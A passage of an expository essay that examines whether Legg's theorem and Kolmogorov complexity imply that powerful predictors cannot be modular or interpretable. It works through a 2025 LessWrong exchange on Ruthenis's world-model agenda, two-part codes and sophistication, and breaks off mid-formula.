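# Does high algorithmic complexity rule out modular, interpretable structure?

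## The argument that powerful predictors must be opaque, and the terms it uses

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed it in 1965 as a way to measure the information in a single object, such as a text or an image file, without using probabilities. In debates about artificial intelligence, some researchers use it to argue that the best predictors will be too complex for anyone to understand, because a program that predicts text or weather well has to hold a great deal of information about its subject. Others reply that something can hold an enormous amount of information and still consist of parts that a person can understand one at a time, as an encyclopedia does.

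### The exchange of September 2025

On 22 September 2025 Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems), published *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety post. A world-model is a store of knowledge about how things are and behave, from which one can derive predictions. Ruthenis wants an automatic process to produce one that has no goals of its own and that people can read, so that they could extract, for instance, a recipe for reverse-engineering neural networks. The model should be "easily interpretable", which for Ruthenis means that it uses a symbolic language and that reading it would be like working through a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. It should also be "well-structured", with a top-down hierarchy that a reader can learn and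 then use to find particular information.

One commenter doubted that a model could be both powerful and easily interpretable, largely because of a theorem by Shane Legg. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg started from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. The method has a short, elegant definition, but no computer can carry it out. Legg proved that any powerful method that a computer can carry out must be highly complex. The commenter concluded that greater capability directly means greater complexity, and that this would hold even if researchers showed, as Ruthenis hopes, that the world itself favours certain high-level concepts.

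The respondent, defending the agenda, knew of the theorem but had not studied it in depth, and thought it showed only that powerful predictors have high Kolmogorov complexity. In the respondent's view, that does not make them a "monolithic, irreducibly complex mess". Wikipedia also has high Kolmogorov complexity and contains far more than a person can hold in working memory, but people use it easily because they look up only what they want. The respondent added that the world also seems to divide into small modules that people could understand separately.

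The commenter named Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) as the post closest to the same pessimism. Wyeth also cites Legg's theorem, but adds that in practice large neural networks seem to become very complicated as they learn, and that the people who study their insides have grown more pragmatic, or more pessimistic, about ever understanding them fully. This practical evidence doesn't depend on the theorem being relevant, and better tools could weaken it without refuting the theorem.

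### The argument in numbered steps

Nobody in the exchange wrote the argument out in full. It needs three premises:

1. A powerful predictor must have high Kolmogorov complexity.
2. This holds for predictors of the actual world, and not only for predictors that must cope with every sequence a mathematician can define.
3. Whatever has high Kolmogorov complexity cannot be split into parts that people can understand.

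Therefore people cannot understand powerful predictors of the actual world.

The commenter asserted premise 1, took premise 2 for granted and relied on premise 3 without stating it. The respondent accepted premise 1, at least for the sake of discussion, and agreed that the world's complexity is high, but rejected premise 3. So they disagreed about premise 3, the only step that neither Legg's theorem nor the comment citing it supports.

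Premise 2 deserves more attention than either gave it. Legg's result concerns a predictor that can learn any sequence up to some level of complexity, and the actual world might be a much easier case, since the known laws of physics fit on a few pages. Noosphere89, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, approvingly quotes the reply that a program that reproduces the universe also needs the state just after the Big Bang, which takes a gigantic amount of information to describe. Noosphere89 limits this point to anyone who cannot simulate the universe from its laws by brute force, which includes every predictor that people are likely to build. The reply does show that a complete history of the universe takes a very long program, but no useful predictor reproduces a complete history. The position of each air molecule in a room adds to the program's length, for example, but a weather forecaster can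 ignore nearly all of that information.

An everyday example supports the argument better. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, imagines programmers writing facts such as "tires are usually black" into an AI's source code by hand. There are many types of tire, some are not black, and the black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. Code that covered all such facts would be longer than any ever written. A good predictor needs these facts, and people could not feasibly calculate them from any short law.

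Byrnes goes on to call such code basically inscrutable, and the passage that Noosphere89 quotes likewise moves from a huge model to one that is very hard to interpret. Both state premise 3 in passing. Because premise 3 covers everything with high Kolmogorov complexity, a single exception refutes it, and an encyclopedia looks like one. But this exception doesn't show that predictors are like encyclopedias. A reader can read one Wikipedia article without the others, whereas a predictor is a program whose parts may all have to act together to produce one output. A pessimist can therefore give up premise 3 and defend a narrower claim about predictors, or about the ones that people know how to make.

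Ruthenis anticipated an objection of this kind, that advanced world-models are "inherently messy", and offers the human mind as a counterexample. People think about biology in terms of cells, tissues and organs, and about an economy in terms of its actors and forces, and they understand each part before they put the whole together. But people also recognise faces and grammatical sentences without being able to explain how, which weakens the example. Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that some of what people know may be accessible only through intuition, and would settle for an external model that people understand as well as they understand their own.

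### Kolmogorov complexity

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Three strings, each a million bits long, show how K behaves.

For a string of a million zeros, the Python program `print('0'*10**6)` does the job in 16 characters, or 128 bits. K is tiny.

In the first million binary digits of pi, zeros and ones come up about equally often, as do short patterns of the same length, and ordinary file-compression software can't shrink the string. But a program of a few hundred characters can compute the digits from a known formula for pi, so K is small here too. K depends only on the program's length. It doesn't reflect that this program takes longer to run than the one for zeros, or how hard it would be for someone given the string without a label to discover where it came from.

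With a million coin flips there is almost certainly no such shortcut. A program can always contain the whole string and print it, so K is never much above a million. K is also rarely much below a million, because there are too few short programs. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^20, about one in a million, has a program that saves more than 20 bits. Nearly all strings are therefore incompressible, meaning that they have no description substantially shorter than themselves.

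The length of a program depends on the language, so K has a definite value only once someone has fixed a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program given a suitable interpreter. Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant, which depends on the two computers and not on x. Computer B can produce x by running computer A's shortest program for x with an interpreter for A's language in front of it. If the interpreter has length c, K on B exceeds K on A by at most c, and a second interpreter gives the same kind of bound in the other direction. If c is ten thousand bits, it hardly matters for a string of a billion bits. But it is far longer than a string of twenty bits, so it means little to speak of the complexity of such a short string without naming the computer.

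Ruthenis relies on this constant. A program in one general-purpose language can be expressed in any other by adding an interpreter of fixed length, so Ruthenis argues that translating a world-model into a language people read should also add only a fixed length. This is right about length, but it doesn't make the translation readable. A neural network written in Python is a short loop of multiplications followed by billions of numbers, which are as obscure as before. Ruthenis needs a further argument, about what the shortest description of the world would look like, to show that people could follow the translation.

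K also cannot be computed in general. Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every string x. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The second program consists of the first, a short loop and the number one billion. If it is shorter than a billion bits, it has printed a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, a higher threshold produces the contradiction, because writing a larger number adds only a few bits. In *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete*, an introduction to Kolmogorov's paper, DeDeo remarks that the measure the paper proposes can never ultimately be calculated, and that the paper gave rise to whole subfields and "a thousand misconceptions".

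The length of any program that outputs x is an upper limit on K(x). A shorter program lowers the limit, but in general nobody can tell when it has reached the true value. The compressed size of a trained network's file is one such limit. Statements that a particular network has high Kolmogorov complexity are therefore inferences from theorems or from what the network can do, not measurements.

### Complexity given something else

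If a program receives a string y as input, it may need far fewer bits of its own to print x. The smallest number of bits it can manage with is called the conditional complexity of x given y, written K(x|y). Suppose x is a record of a million coin flips and y is the same record with heads and tails swapped. Each is incompressible, but K(x|y) is a few dozen bits because the program only has to swap every symbol. If y is instead a record of a million other flips, K(x|y) is about a million bits because y contains no useful information about x.

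The same distinction applies to trained networks. Wyeth notes that the algorithms for training and running transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are not very complicated. Given the training data, the training program and the random numbers it used, a short instruction to run the training again reproduces the weights. The weights may therefore have very high complexity, while their complexity given the data, program and random numbers is close to zero. The network's complexity came from the data and the random numbers. This does not make the weights any easier to read, because carrying out the short instruction takes months of computation that no person could follow.

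Conditional complexity also makes the respondent's argument more precise. Ruthenis describes human understanding as a sequence of "locally simple" steps, each simple given the steps before it, which means that K(step | earlier steps) is small for every step. A million steps of a thousand bits each can add up to a billion bits, so the whole can be highly complex even though each step is simple. But a step with low conditional complexity can still be too hard for a person to follow if it draws on too many earlier steps. A program that combines forty thousand earlier steps can be as short as one that combines three.

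### Module, hierarchy, interpretable

A module is a part of a system whose inner workings one can describe with little reference to the rest. A car's water pump is a module because an engineer can explain how it works after specifying what flows in and out. A hierarchy arranges modules in levels, where each module consists of smaller ones and belongs to a larger one, as cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs.

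A system is interpretable if a person, with tools, can find out how it produces its outputs and use this knowledge to predict or change them. This definition is looser than Ruthenis's "easily interpretable" because it does not require a symbolic language and allows the work of interpreting to take a long time. The explanation must still support predictions or repairs that succeed, so a plausible story about the system is not enough.

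A system can be modular without being interpretable. In an encyclopedia written in an undeciphered script, for example, readers could see the separate articles and the cross-references between them but couldn't read any entry. The commenter had attacked the claim that a powerful model could be easily interpretable, while the respondent defended the claim that it could be well-structured, as the encyclopedia is. Refuting premise 3 requires parts that are both separate and interpretable.

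### The world, the function and the implementation

People in this debate use "complex" to describe three different things. The first is the world, or whatever part of it generates the data. The second is the function a predictor computes, which maps each possible beginning of a sequence to probabilities for the next symbol. The third is the implementation, the particular weights or lines of code that compute this function.

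A function that predicts the world can be far simpler than the world itself. A million flips of a fair coin have a complexity of about a million bits, but the best available predictor is a one-line rule that assigns a probability of one half to heads and one half to tails on every flip. The rule can be this simple because the rest of the complexity is noise, which can't be predicted.

A single function has infinitely many implementations. Swapping two neurons in a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. Similarly, programs called obfuscators rewrite readable code as tangled code with identical behaviour. Obfuscation increases a program's Kolmogorov complexity by at most roughly the length of the obfuscator and its settings, which is negligible for a large program. The two versions are therefore almost equally complex,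 even though the obfuscated one is far harder to understand.

Legg's theorem sets a minimum length for any program that predicts powerfully, so it applies to every implementation, neat or tangled. The respondent's remark about small modules was about the world, but interpretability is a property of implementations. Even if the world is made of separable parts, a network's weights may not separate along the same lines. "People cannot understand powerful predictors" may therefore mean that no implementation of a powerful predictor is intelligible, or only that the networks training happens to produce are not. Ruthenis could accept the weaker second claim and keep the agenda. Ruthenis allows that neural networks may contain neat structures to which people lack the "key", and proposes to build a different implementation that comes with one.

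## Why powerful predictors must be complex

The premise that a powerful predictor must have high Kolmogorov complexity rests on a theorem Legg proved in 2006. A predictor here is a program that reads an endless sequence of zeros and ones and, given the symbols so far, always outputs a guess at the next one. It learns the sequence if every guess after some point is right. Legg gives predictors unlimited time and memory and sets no deadline for reaching that point. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg leaves out sequences that no program can print, because no program can learn them either.

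### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

For any predictor p, there is an infinite binary sequence that p gets wrong at every step. Each symbol is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the symbols before it. For example, if p first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 101010..., a very simple pattern.

This procedure is itself a program. It consists of p and a short wrapper that calls p, reverses the answer, prints it and adds it to the record. In Python the wrapper takes about 50 characters, or 400 bits, whatever p is. The complexity of the flipped sequence therefore exceeds that of p by at most a constant c of about this size:

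K(flipped sequence) ≤ K(p) + c.

The trick is older than Legg's paper, which added the count of bits. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a formal logic of induction. Putnam held that such a method should eventually detect every pattern a program can generate, and that a program should be able to carry out the method. No method meets both conditions, because the second allows someone to build a flipped sequence.

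Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses does not help, since the wrapper can print whichever symbol p rates as less likely. Leshem (2026) proves in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* that for every computable predictor of this kind, there is a sequence on which its expected error rate is at least a third, but which another program predicts perfectly. The bound is a third rather than a half only because Leshem's wrapper uses rough approximations of the predictor's probabilities.

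The trick doesn't work against Solomonoff induction, because the wrapper has to run the predictor and no program can run Solomonoff induction. In *Universal probability-free prediction*, Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) relax computability less and still get universal systems. Their systems may decline to predict, and they list the continuations they rule out one by one without ever indicating that the list is complete. One of these systems does at least as well as every other, up to a constant factor in the number of errors. Vovk and Pavlovic note that there is generally no universal system if a program must be able to decide whether a continuation is on the list.

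### The lower bound

Suppose now that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn its own flipped sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the complexity of the flipped sequence is at most K(p) + c. Hence

K(p) > n − c.

By Legg's Theorem 4.3, a predictor that learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself have a complexity above 999,600 bits, if the theorem's constant c is 400 bits.

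Legg proves that a predictor can be simpler than the sequence it predicts. For example, a sequence of a million coin flips followed by zeros forever has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a one-line program that always guesses 0 learns it after about half a million mistakes. If the million flips repeat forever instead, a short program that looks for repetitions learns the sequence once it has seen them repeat. These predictors can be short because they don't have to contain the flips. The bound in Theorem 4.3 comes from requiring one program to learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

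Some individual sequences do require a complex predictor, and Legg shows how to construct them. The construction starts with all predictors shorter than n bits. At each step, it finds the one with the fewest mistakes so far and prints the opposite of its prediction. Each step adds a mistake to the predictor that had the fewest, so they all keep making mistakes forever. The program that prints this sequence needs only a fixed procedure and the number of predictors it started with, which together take little more than n bits. For each n there is therefore a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn, however much of the sequence it is given.

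### The predictor that nearly attains the bound

Legg also describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and is only slightly longer than n bits (Lemma 4.2). There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of length up to n. Some of them print symbols forever, and these produce the sequences that the predictor has to learn. The others stop, or go on computing without printing anything more. Let h be the number that print forever. The predictor stores h, and after seeing k symbols it makes its next guess as follows:

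1. Run all programs of length up to n in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols.
2. Discard those whose first k symbols differ from the observed ones.
3. Output symbol k + 1 of the first remaining program in alphabetical order, or a fixed symbol if none remains.

Early guesses can be wrong because the first h programs to print k + 1 symbols may include one that later stops printing. But there are only finitely many such programs, and each prints a finite number of symbols. Once k is large enough, none of them prints k + 1 symbols, so the h programs that do are exactly the ones that print forever. The predictor then needs only enough symbols to tell their sequences apart.

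The predictor needs h, the number of programs that print forever. Imagine a toy computer with 14 possible programs of up to three bits, five of which print forever. After an hour, four have printed ten symbols and the other ten are silent. No general method can determine whether a silent program will print again, so a predictor without h cannot determine whether to keep waiting. A predictor that stores the number 5 waits for exactly one more program. Recording whether each of the 14 programs prints forever would take 14 bits, but storing the count takes only three or four. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, similarly explains in *The Halting Probability Omega* that the number of programs that halt, out of N, takes about log2 N bits to store and is enough to determine which ones halt.

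For n equal to a million, h takes up to 1,000,001 bits, plus about 40 bits to mark where the number ends. If the loop takes 5,000 bits, a generous estimate, it makes up about half a per cent of the predictor. The complete predictor has complexity at least n − c (Theorem 4.3), and the loop contributes only a constant, so h must be nearly incompressible, like a sequence of coin flips.

Yet the program is easy to understand. Someone who reads the three steps knows how the program makes each guess and what the stored number means. They can also change its behaviour in a controlled way, for example by removing a program that prints forever from the list and lowering h by one, so that the predictor ignores that program. They can also work out what happens if h is wrong. The predictor eventually waits forever if h is too high, and it may miss the slowest programs and never learn their sequences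 if h is too low.

Legg's theorem shows that a powerful predictor's program must contain many bits, but the proof puts no condition on their arrangement. The simplest known example is a short, orderly loop with a stored number, h, so the theorem alone does not show that powerful predictors are unstructured. The example is still little help to anyone who wants to build a legible predictor. Nobody can calculate h for large n, the loop would take too long to run, and the stored number has no parts that a person could study separately. We can understand this predictor despite its complexity because one sentence explains what all its bits are for. That is unlikely to be true of a predictor that stores facts about tires and street names.

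### What no proof can certify

Legg draws a further conclusion, about the limits of mathematics (Theorem 7.1). Choose a formal system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, in which a computer can check proofs. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one that some particular predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and that then prints p. This search program is short. It contains the axioms, a proof checker and the number n, which takes only about log2 n bits to write down. If the search ever succeeded, p would have a description of that length. But by Theorem 4.3 a predictor with this power has a complexity of at least about n. For large n the two requirements conflict, so the search never succeeds and no such proof exists. (The original paper prints one inequality in this argument the wrong way round; Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008),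 in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, print it correctly.)

Legg estimates, without giving the calculation, that the barrier lies at an n on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and computer. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long, so the barrier occurs at very low complexity.

It blocks statements of only one form. For the predictor with the stored count, Legg's Lemma 4.2 proves that if the number is the true h, the predictor learns every sequence up to n, but we cannot prove that a particular string of digits is the true h. Chaitin reports a similar barrier in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* for the halting probability, the chance that a program chosen by coin flips halts. No theory with substantially fewer than N bits of axioms can yield the first N bits of that probability.

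Other properties can still be proved. One can prove that a neural network of fixed size finishes each prediction within a certain number of multiplications. For a suitably built program, one can prove that it never outputs a forbidden symbol, or that changing one part doesn't affect the output of another. People who want to understand or control a system often need these facts, which can be proved without establishing how powerful the predictor is. Legg also says that highly complex theories of prediction will be very difficult to analyse, so the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That may be right, but it does not follow from the incompleteness proof, and Legg analyses the predictor of Lemma 4.2 in half a page.

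### Sequences too slow to matter

The proof of Theorem 4.3 uses a sequence constructed to defeat the predictor. Some real processes can also defeat predictors. For example, traders who know a forecasting rule can make it fail by betting against it for profit. But tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on the forecast. If adversarial sequences are the only reason predictors must be complex, a weather predictor could perhaps be much simpler.

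Legg's Lemma 6.2 shows that a single predictor of constant size can learn every sequence, however complex, for which some program, beyond some point, outputs the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of length up to n for 2^(n+1) steps each. It keeps the programs whose output matches the observed symbols and extends at least one symbol further, then predicts the next symbol output by the first of these in a fixed order. Once n is large enough, the right program is always among those kept, and each wrong program ahead of it in the order eventually fails to match.

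Any sequence that people could compute far enough to matter in practice meets this condition. Legg adds that the limit could grow much faster, for example as 2^(2^n), without changing the result. Therefore, only sequences that are practically impossible to compute force a predictor with unlimited time to be complex. For such a predictor, greater capability does not directly mean greater complexity on any sequence of practical interest, contrary to what the LessWrong commenter who cited the theorem concluded.

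The drawback is running time. Guessing the next symbol after n symbols means running about 2^(n+1) programs for 2^(n+1) steps each, or about 2^(2n+2) steps in total. A machine that carries out 10^18 steps a second would need about five seconds to guess after 30 symbols and about 160,000 years after 50.

In recent work, Leshem finds the same trade-off for a different class, the primitive recursive programs. Every loop in these programs has a number of repetitions fixed before the loop begins, so the program always stops. Leshem constructs one computable predictor whose long-run average error on any sequence is no higher than that of any primitive recursive predictor. This predictor cannot itself be primitive recursive. If it were, another member of the class could perfectly predict the sequence formed by always doing the opposite of what it predicts. Leshem notes that the construction also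 works for narrower classes, such as predictors limited to polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A program that competes with a whole class can be short, but it has to compute things that the members of the class cannot.

### When running time is limited

Real predictors cannot spend 160,000 years on a symbol. Legg remarks that the theorem also holds for complexity measures that count running time as well as length, because reversing one bit adds almost nothing to the complexity under any reasonable measure. Legg does not work out a case, but the following derivation is short.

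The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced a convenient measure that adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) gives this definition and notes that the resulting complexity, unlike Kolmogorov's, is computable. The survey *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) gives a reason for taking the logarithm. Running one program inside another adds a fixed number of bits to the length and multiplies the running time by a fixed factor, which the logarithm turns into a fixed number of added bits.

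For endless sequences the relevant time is the number of steps per symbol. Let the cost of a sequence be the smallest value of

length + log2(steps per symbol)

among the programs that print it. Now take a predictor of L bits that uses at most 2^60 steps per guess and keeps its working memory from one guess to the next. The program for its flipped sequence is L + c bits long and takes barely more than 2^60 steps per symbol. The flipped sequence therefore costs at most about L + c + 60. If the predictor learns every sequence of cost up to n, the flipped sequence must cost more than n, so

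L > n − 60 − c, approximately.

Leaving the constant aside, the predictor is at least about n − 60 bits long.

Computing for longer barely lowers this bound, because doubling the time per guess lowers it by only one bit. A machine that runs 10^18 steps a second takes about a second to run 2^60 steps. If it spent the age of the universe on each guess, the 60 in the formula would rise to about 118, which is still negligible when n is a billion.

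The flipped sequence takes slightly more steps per symbol than the predictor does, so the bound applies only if the predictor must learn some sequences that are slower to compute than its own predictions. If every sequence takes at most 2^50 steps per symbol and the predictor may take 2^60, a short predictor can learn them all by trying programs one after another. It runs each candidate from the beginning, several symbols per turn, until the candidate catches up with the observations, and moves on to the next at the first mismatch or if the candidate runs too slowly. Eventually it reaches a program that matches the sequence forever. But a program of a thousand bits has about 2^1000 others ahead of it, so the predictor would need an impractically large number of symbols before it became useful.

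Thus, when a short predictor is useless on sequences that are feasible to compute, the main reason is a lack of data. Legg saw that the theory would have to limit both the programs that generate sequences and those that predict them, and to consider how quickly a predictor learns. He warned that this would make the analysis much harder.

In *Learning with Simulators* (2026), Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues study a learner that receives a series of data points and has to label each one 0 or 1. An unknown process generates the points in polynomial time, and the labels follow one fixed rule from a class that is not too flexible. They prove that a single algorithm can learn in every such setting, given a routine that finds a rule to fit past examples. The algorithm stays the same length however complex the process is, but the guaranteed limit on its mistakes rises with the process's time-limited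 Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithm may also take longer to run than the process.

Cryptography limits what practical predictors can learn. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that the most general learning problems, which cover every source of examples that a program can sample efficiently, are intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures hold. For example, a program of a few thousand bits can use a modern cipher with a secret 256-bit key to quickly print a stream of symbols, and nobody expects any practical predictor without the key to do better than chance on it. Theorem 4.3 applies to predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n. A language model fails on such ciphers, so it meets that condition only for small n, and the theorem gives only a small lower bound on its complexity. If the model has billions of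 bits of complexity, the theorem doesn't explain why.

Training aims for a low average error, not success on every sequence. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, builds on work by Li and Teng to describe how large the error on individual environments can still be. Suppose a predictor's average loss exceeds that of an ideal universal predictor by η bits. On an environment of complexity K, its accumulated error can then exceed the ideal predictor's by an amount of the order of η × 2^K, and infinitely many environments reach this order. The ideal predictor gives such environments a weight of about 2^−K, so large errors on them hardly affect the average. If η is a thousandth of a bit, η × 2^K exceeds 1,000 at a complexity of 20 bits. A predictor can therefore come very close to the ideal on average and still lack the power that Legg's theorem assumes.

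### The number of facts

A better reason to expect predictors of the actual world to be complex is that they need to contain a lot of information before they receive any particular input. A person who types half a sentence about a muddy tire doesn't first give the program a trillion examples from which it could learn what tires look like.

Byrnes made this point in a post on 6 August 2025. Since programmers can't feasibly write all such facts into the code by hand, they must write a learning algorithm that finds them. That algorithm may be short and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and people still called the model's 175 billion learned numbers inscrutable. Byrnes also argues that replacing those numbers with a huge diagram of causes and effects would not make the model more legible if the diagram had billions of unlabelled connections. Byrnes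 thinks making the model a million times smaller would not work either. The average adult knows 20,000 words, so 175,000 numbers would leave fewer than nine for each word and everything a person knows about it.

Kolmogorov complexity gives a lower bound on a predictor's complexity without using a flipped sequence. Suppose a predictor correctly answers N yes-or-no questions about the world from the questions alone. Running it on the questions prints the answers, so its complexity must be at least the complexity of the answers given the questions, minus a constant. If no short rule yields the answers, the bound is about N bits.

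The predictor need not be perfect for the argument to work. If it errs on a fraction r of the questions, with r below one half, a list of its errors is enough to correct it. Leshem uses the same step to relate error rates to complexity. Such a list takes about N × H(r) bits, where

H(r) = −r log2 r − (1 − r) log2(1 − r).

If the predictor and the list together contain N bits, the predictor must contain at least about N × (1 − H(r)) of them. At an error rate of 11 per cent, H(r) is one half, so a program that gets 89 per cent of a billion such answers right has a complexity of at least about half a billion bits.

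Unlike Legg's theorem, this argument applies to a predictor of one particular world and does not rely on a sequence constructed to defeat it. Its weak point is the size of N, because many facts follow from others. For example, someone who knows that manufacturers add soot to rubber can work out the usual colour of tires and of many hoses. The number that matters is what remains after removing all such redundancy, and nobody can calculate it because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Still, people could not calculate the past tense of "go", the names of the streets in Lyon or the dates of every parliament from the laws of nature. This makes Premise 2 very plausible, though it is a judgement about the world and not a theorem.

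The same grounds do not support premise 3. Byrnes expects hand-written code for so many facts to be inscrutable because of its length. But "tires are usually black" is only four words long, and most of its exceptions can be stated just as briefly. This kind of complexity comes from having a very large number of items, and a person can understand almost any one of them without reading the rest.

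## What Kolmogorov complexity counts and what it misses

A billion bits of facts that follow from no short rule have the same Kolmogorov complexity as a record of a billion coin flips, about a billion bits, even though only the facts are useful for prediction. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (Okamoto, 2019) gives a similar example. If a chimpanzee hits 1,000 letter keys at random, the resulting string has a complexity of about 4,700 bits. A passage of the same length from a Shakespeare play has a lower complexity, because the regularities of English allow a shorter description.

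Kolmogorov complexity counts both the regularities in an object and the noise that remains. There is nothing to understand in noise, so the argument that complex predictors must be opaque has to be about the regularities.

### The two-part code

A two-part code describes an object x in a way that keeps these apart. The first part is a program that lists a set A of strings with the same regularities as x. The second part is the position of x in that list, which takes log2 |A| bits, where |A| is the number of strings in A. The two parts together determine x, so, up to a constant,

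K(x) ≤ K(A) + log2 |A|.

The model can also be a probability distribution P. The second part then takes about log2(1/P(x)) bits, so it is short when P(x) is high. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that makes the whole code shortest.

Finding a shortest two-part code does not by itself separate regularity from noise, because the set that contains only x always gives a shortest code, with everything in the first part. The usual remedy, which Fortnow (2026) describes in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, is to take the simplest set among those that give a shortest code.

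Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, makes a similar choice. Call x typical of A if, for someone who already has A, there is no way to specify x that is much shorter than its position in the list:

K(x|A) > log2 |A| − c,

where c is a small allowance. In its simplest version, the sophistication of x is the smallest K(A) among all sets of which x is typical. Taking the smallest matters because a model can contain irrelevant material. *Algorithmic statistics* gives the example of the set of all n-bit strings with one incompressible string removed. Nearly every other string is still typical of this set, but its description takes about n bits, because it has to specify the missing string.

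A string that repeats the pattern 01 half a million times has very small K and very small sophistication. The set containing only this string can be described in a few hundred bits, and the second part of the two-part description is empty because the set has no other members.

For a million coin flips, the model is the set of all million-bit strings. Its description is a short loop and the number one million. The second part, which identifies this record within the set, takes a million bits because nothing distinguishes the record from the others. K is therefore about a million, but sophistication is again tiny.

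A long text contains both regularity and noise. Suppose a program writes 100 million sentences such as "Town 482913 was founded in 1407." There are a million towns, 1,024 possible years and 32 ways to phrase the sentence. The program picks the town and the phrasing at random each time. Each town has one fixed founding year, and the years follow no rule. Suppose also that the grammar and vocabulary take 100,000 bits to describe.

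If the model contains only the grammar, the second part of the code needs 35 bits per sentence: 20 for the town, 5 for the phrasing and 10 for the year. That comes to 3.5 billion bits. Adding a table of all the years lengthens the model by 10 million bits and cuts the second part to 25 bits per sentence, or 2.5 billion in total. The whole code is then about 2.51 billion bits long, and the model makes up 0.4 per cent of it. A record of 2.51 billion coin flips would have the same K, though it would contain no facts.

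### When a fact moves into the model

A town's year takes 10 bits at every mention if it is in the leftover part, but it is stored only once if it is in the model. If the model stores years for only some towns, each entry takes 30 bits, 20 for the town's number and 10 for the year. An entry saves 10 bits per mention, so it shortens the total description from the fourth mention on. A town that appears once stays out of the model, and its year looks just like noise. As the text grows, rarer towns reach a fourth mention and the model grows too.

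*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as the first part of a two-part code, with the second part being the text encoded using the model's predictions. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the shortest possible second part for each model size. A small model shortens the second part most by storing grammar, which recurs in every sentence. Larger models add common facts, then rarer ones. Once only noise remains, any further bits go into memorising accidents, such as which wording a particular sentence happened to use, so a long model need not contain much structure.

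Pan and colleagues tested this on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. As they increased the size of the networks, the error on the most frequent facts fell first. At each size, even a thoroughly trained network failed to learn facts that appeared less often than a certain threshold, and it made up answers instead. When space is limited, more frequent facts take it up first, so four mentions are no longer enough.

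### The trouble with sophistication

Sophistication doesn't require the model to predict each sentence separately from a fixed store of knowledge, as the calculation for the towns assumed. Let A be the set of all texts of this kind in which every town keeps the same year throughout. A program of about 100,000 bits can list A, and the text is typical of A. The text's position in the list takes about 2.51 billion bits, which now include the 10 million bits for the years. The total is unchanged, but the model has shrunk to the grammar and a rule of consistency. Under sophistication, a table of arbitrary facts therefore counts as noise however often the text repeats them, which makes sophistication a poor measure of what a predictor has to know.

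*Algorithmic statistics* uses a counting argument to show that some strings nevertheless have high sophistication. Fewer than 2^300,001 sets have a description of at most 300,000 bits. The ones with at most 2^600,000 members together contain fewer than 2^900,001 strings, so most million-bit strings belong to none of them. Let u be the alphabetically first such string.

A program can find u by running all descriptions of up to 300,000 bits until every one that will ever halt has halted. To determine when to stop, it needs only the description that runs longest before halting, so K(u) is only about 300,000 bits. Any set that contains u and has a description of at most 300,000 bits must have more than 2^600,000 members. Specifying u's position in such a set therefore takes over 600,000 bits, twice as many as specifying u directly. This means u is not typical of any such set, and nearly all of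 its complexity is sophistication. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov called strings like u random only in a negative sense, because no simple model fits them. Coin flips, which are typical of a simple model, are random in a positive sense.

The argument defines u but doesn't give its digits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain why examples of highly sophisticated strings are so hard to find. Chaitin proved that a formal system can't prove that any particular string's K exceeds a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, a result related to the barrier Legg found for predictors. A string's sophistication is at most about as large as its K, so the system can't prove that the sophistication exceeds that limit either. Finzi and colleagues add that the shortest programs for highly sophisticated strings run for longer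 than any computable function of the sophistication. The search for u, for instance, has to wait for the slowest of about 2^300,001 programs.

Such strings also hardly ever turn up by chance. *Algorithmic statistics* shows that the probability that a short program using coin flips prints an n-bit string with no good model of up to α bits is at most about 2^−α times some power of n. Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects*, shows that when the length isn't fixed, such objects stay rare if the models are probability distributions but are frequent if the models have to be finite sets.

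### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that takes limited computing time into account. Let X be a random source of datasets n bits long, and let T be a limit on the number of computing steps. Consider every program P that can, within this limit, calculate the probability of a given dataset and also generate datasets with those probabilities. Let P* be the program that minimises

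|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

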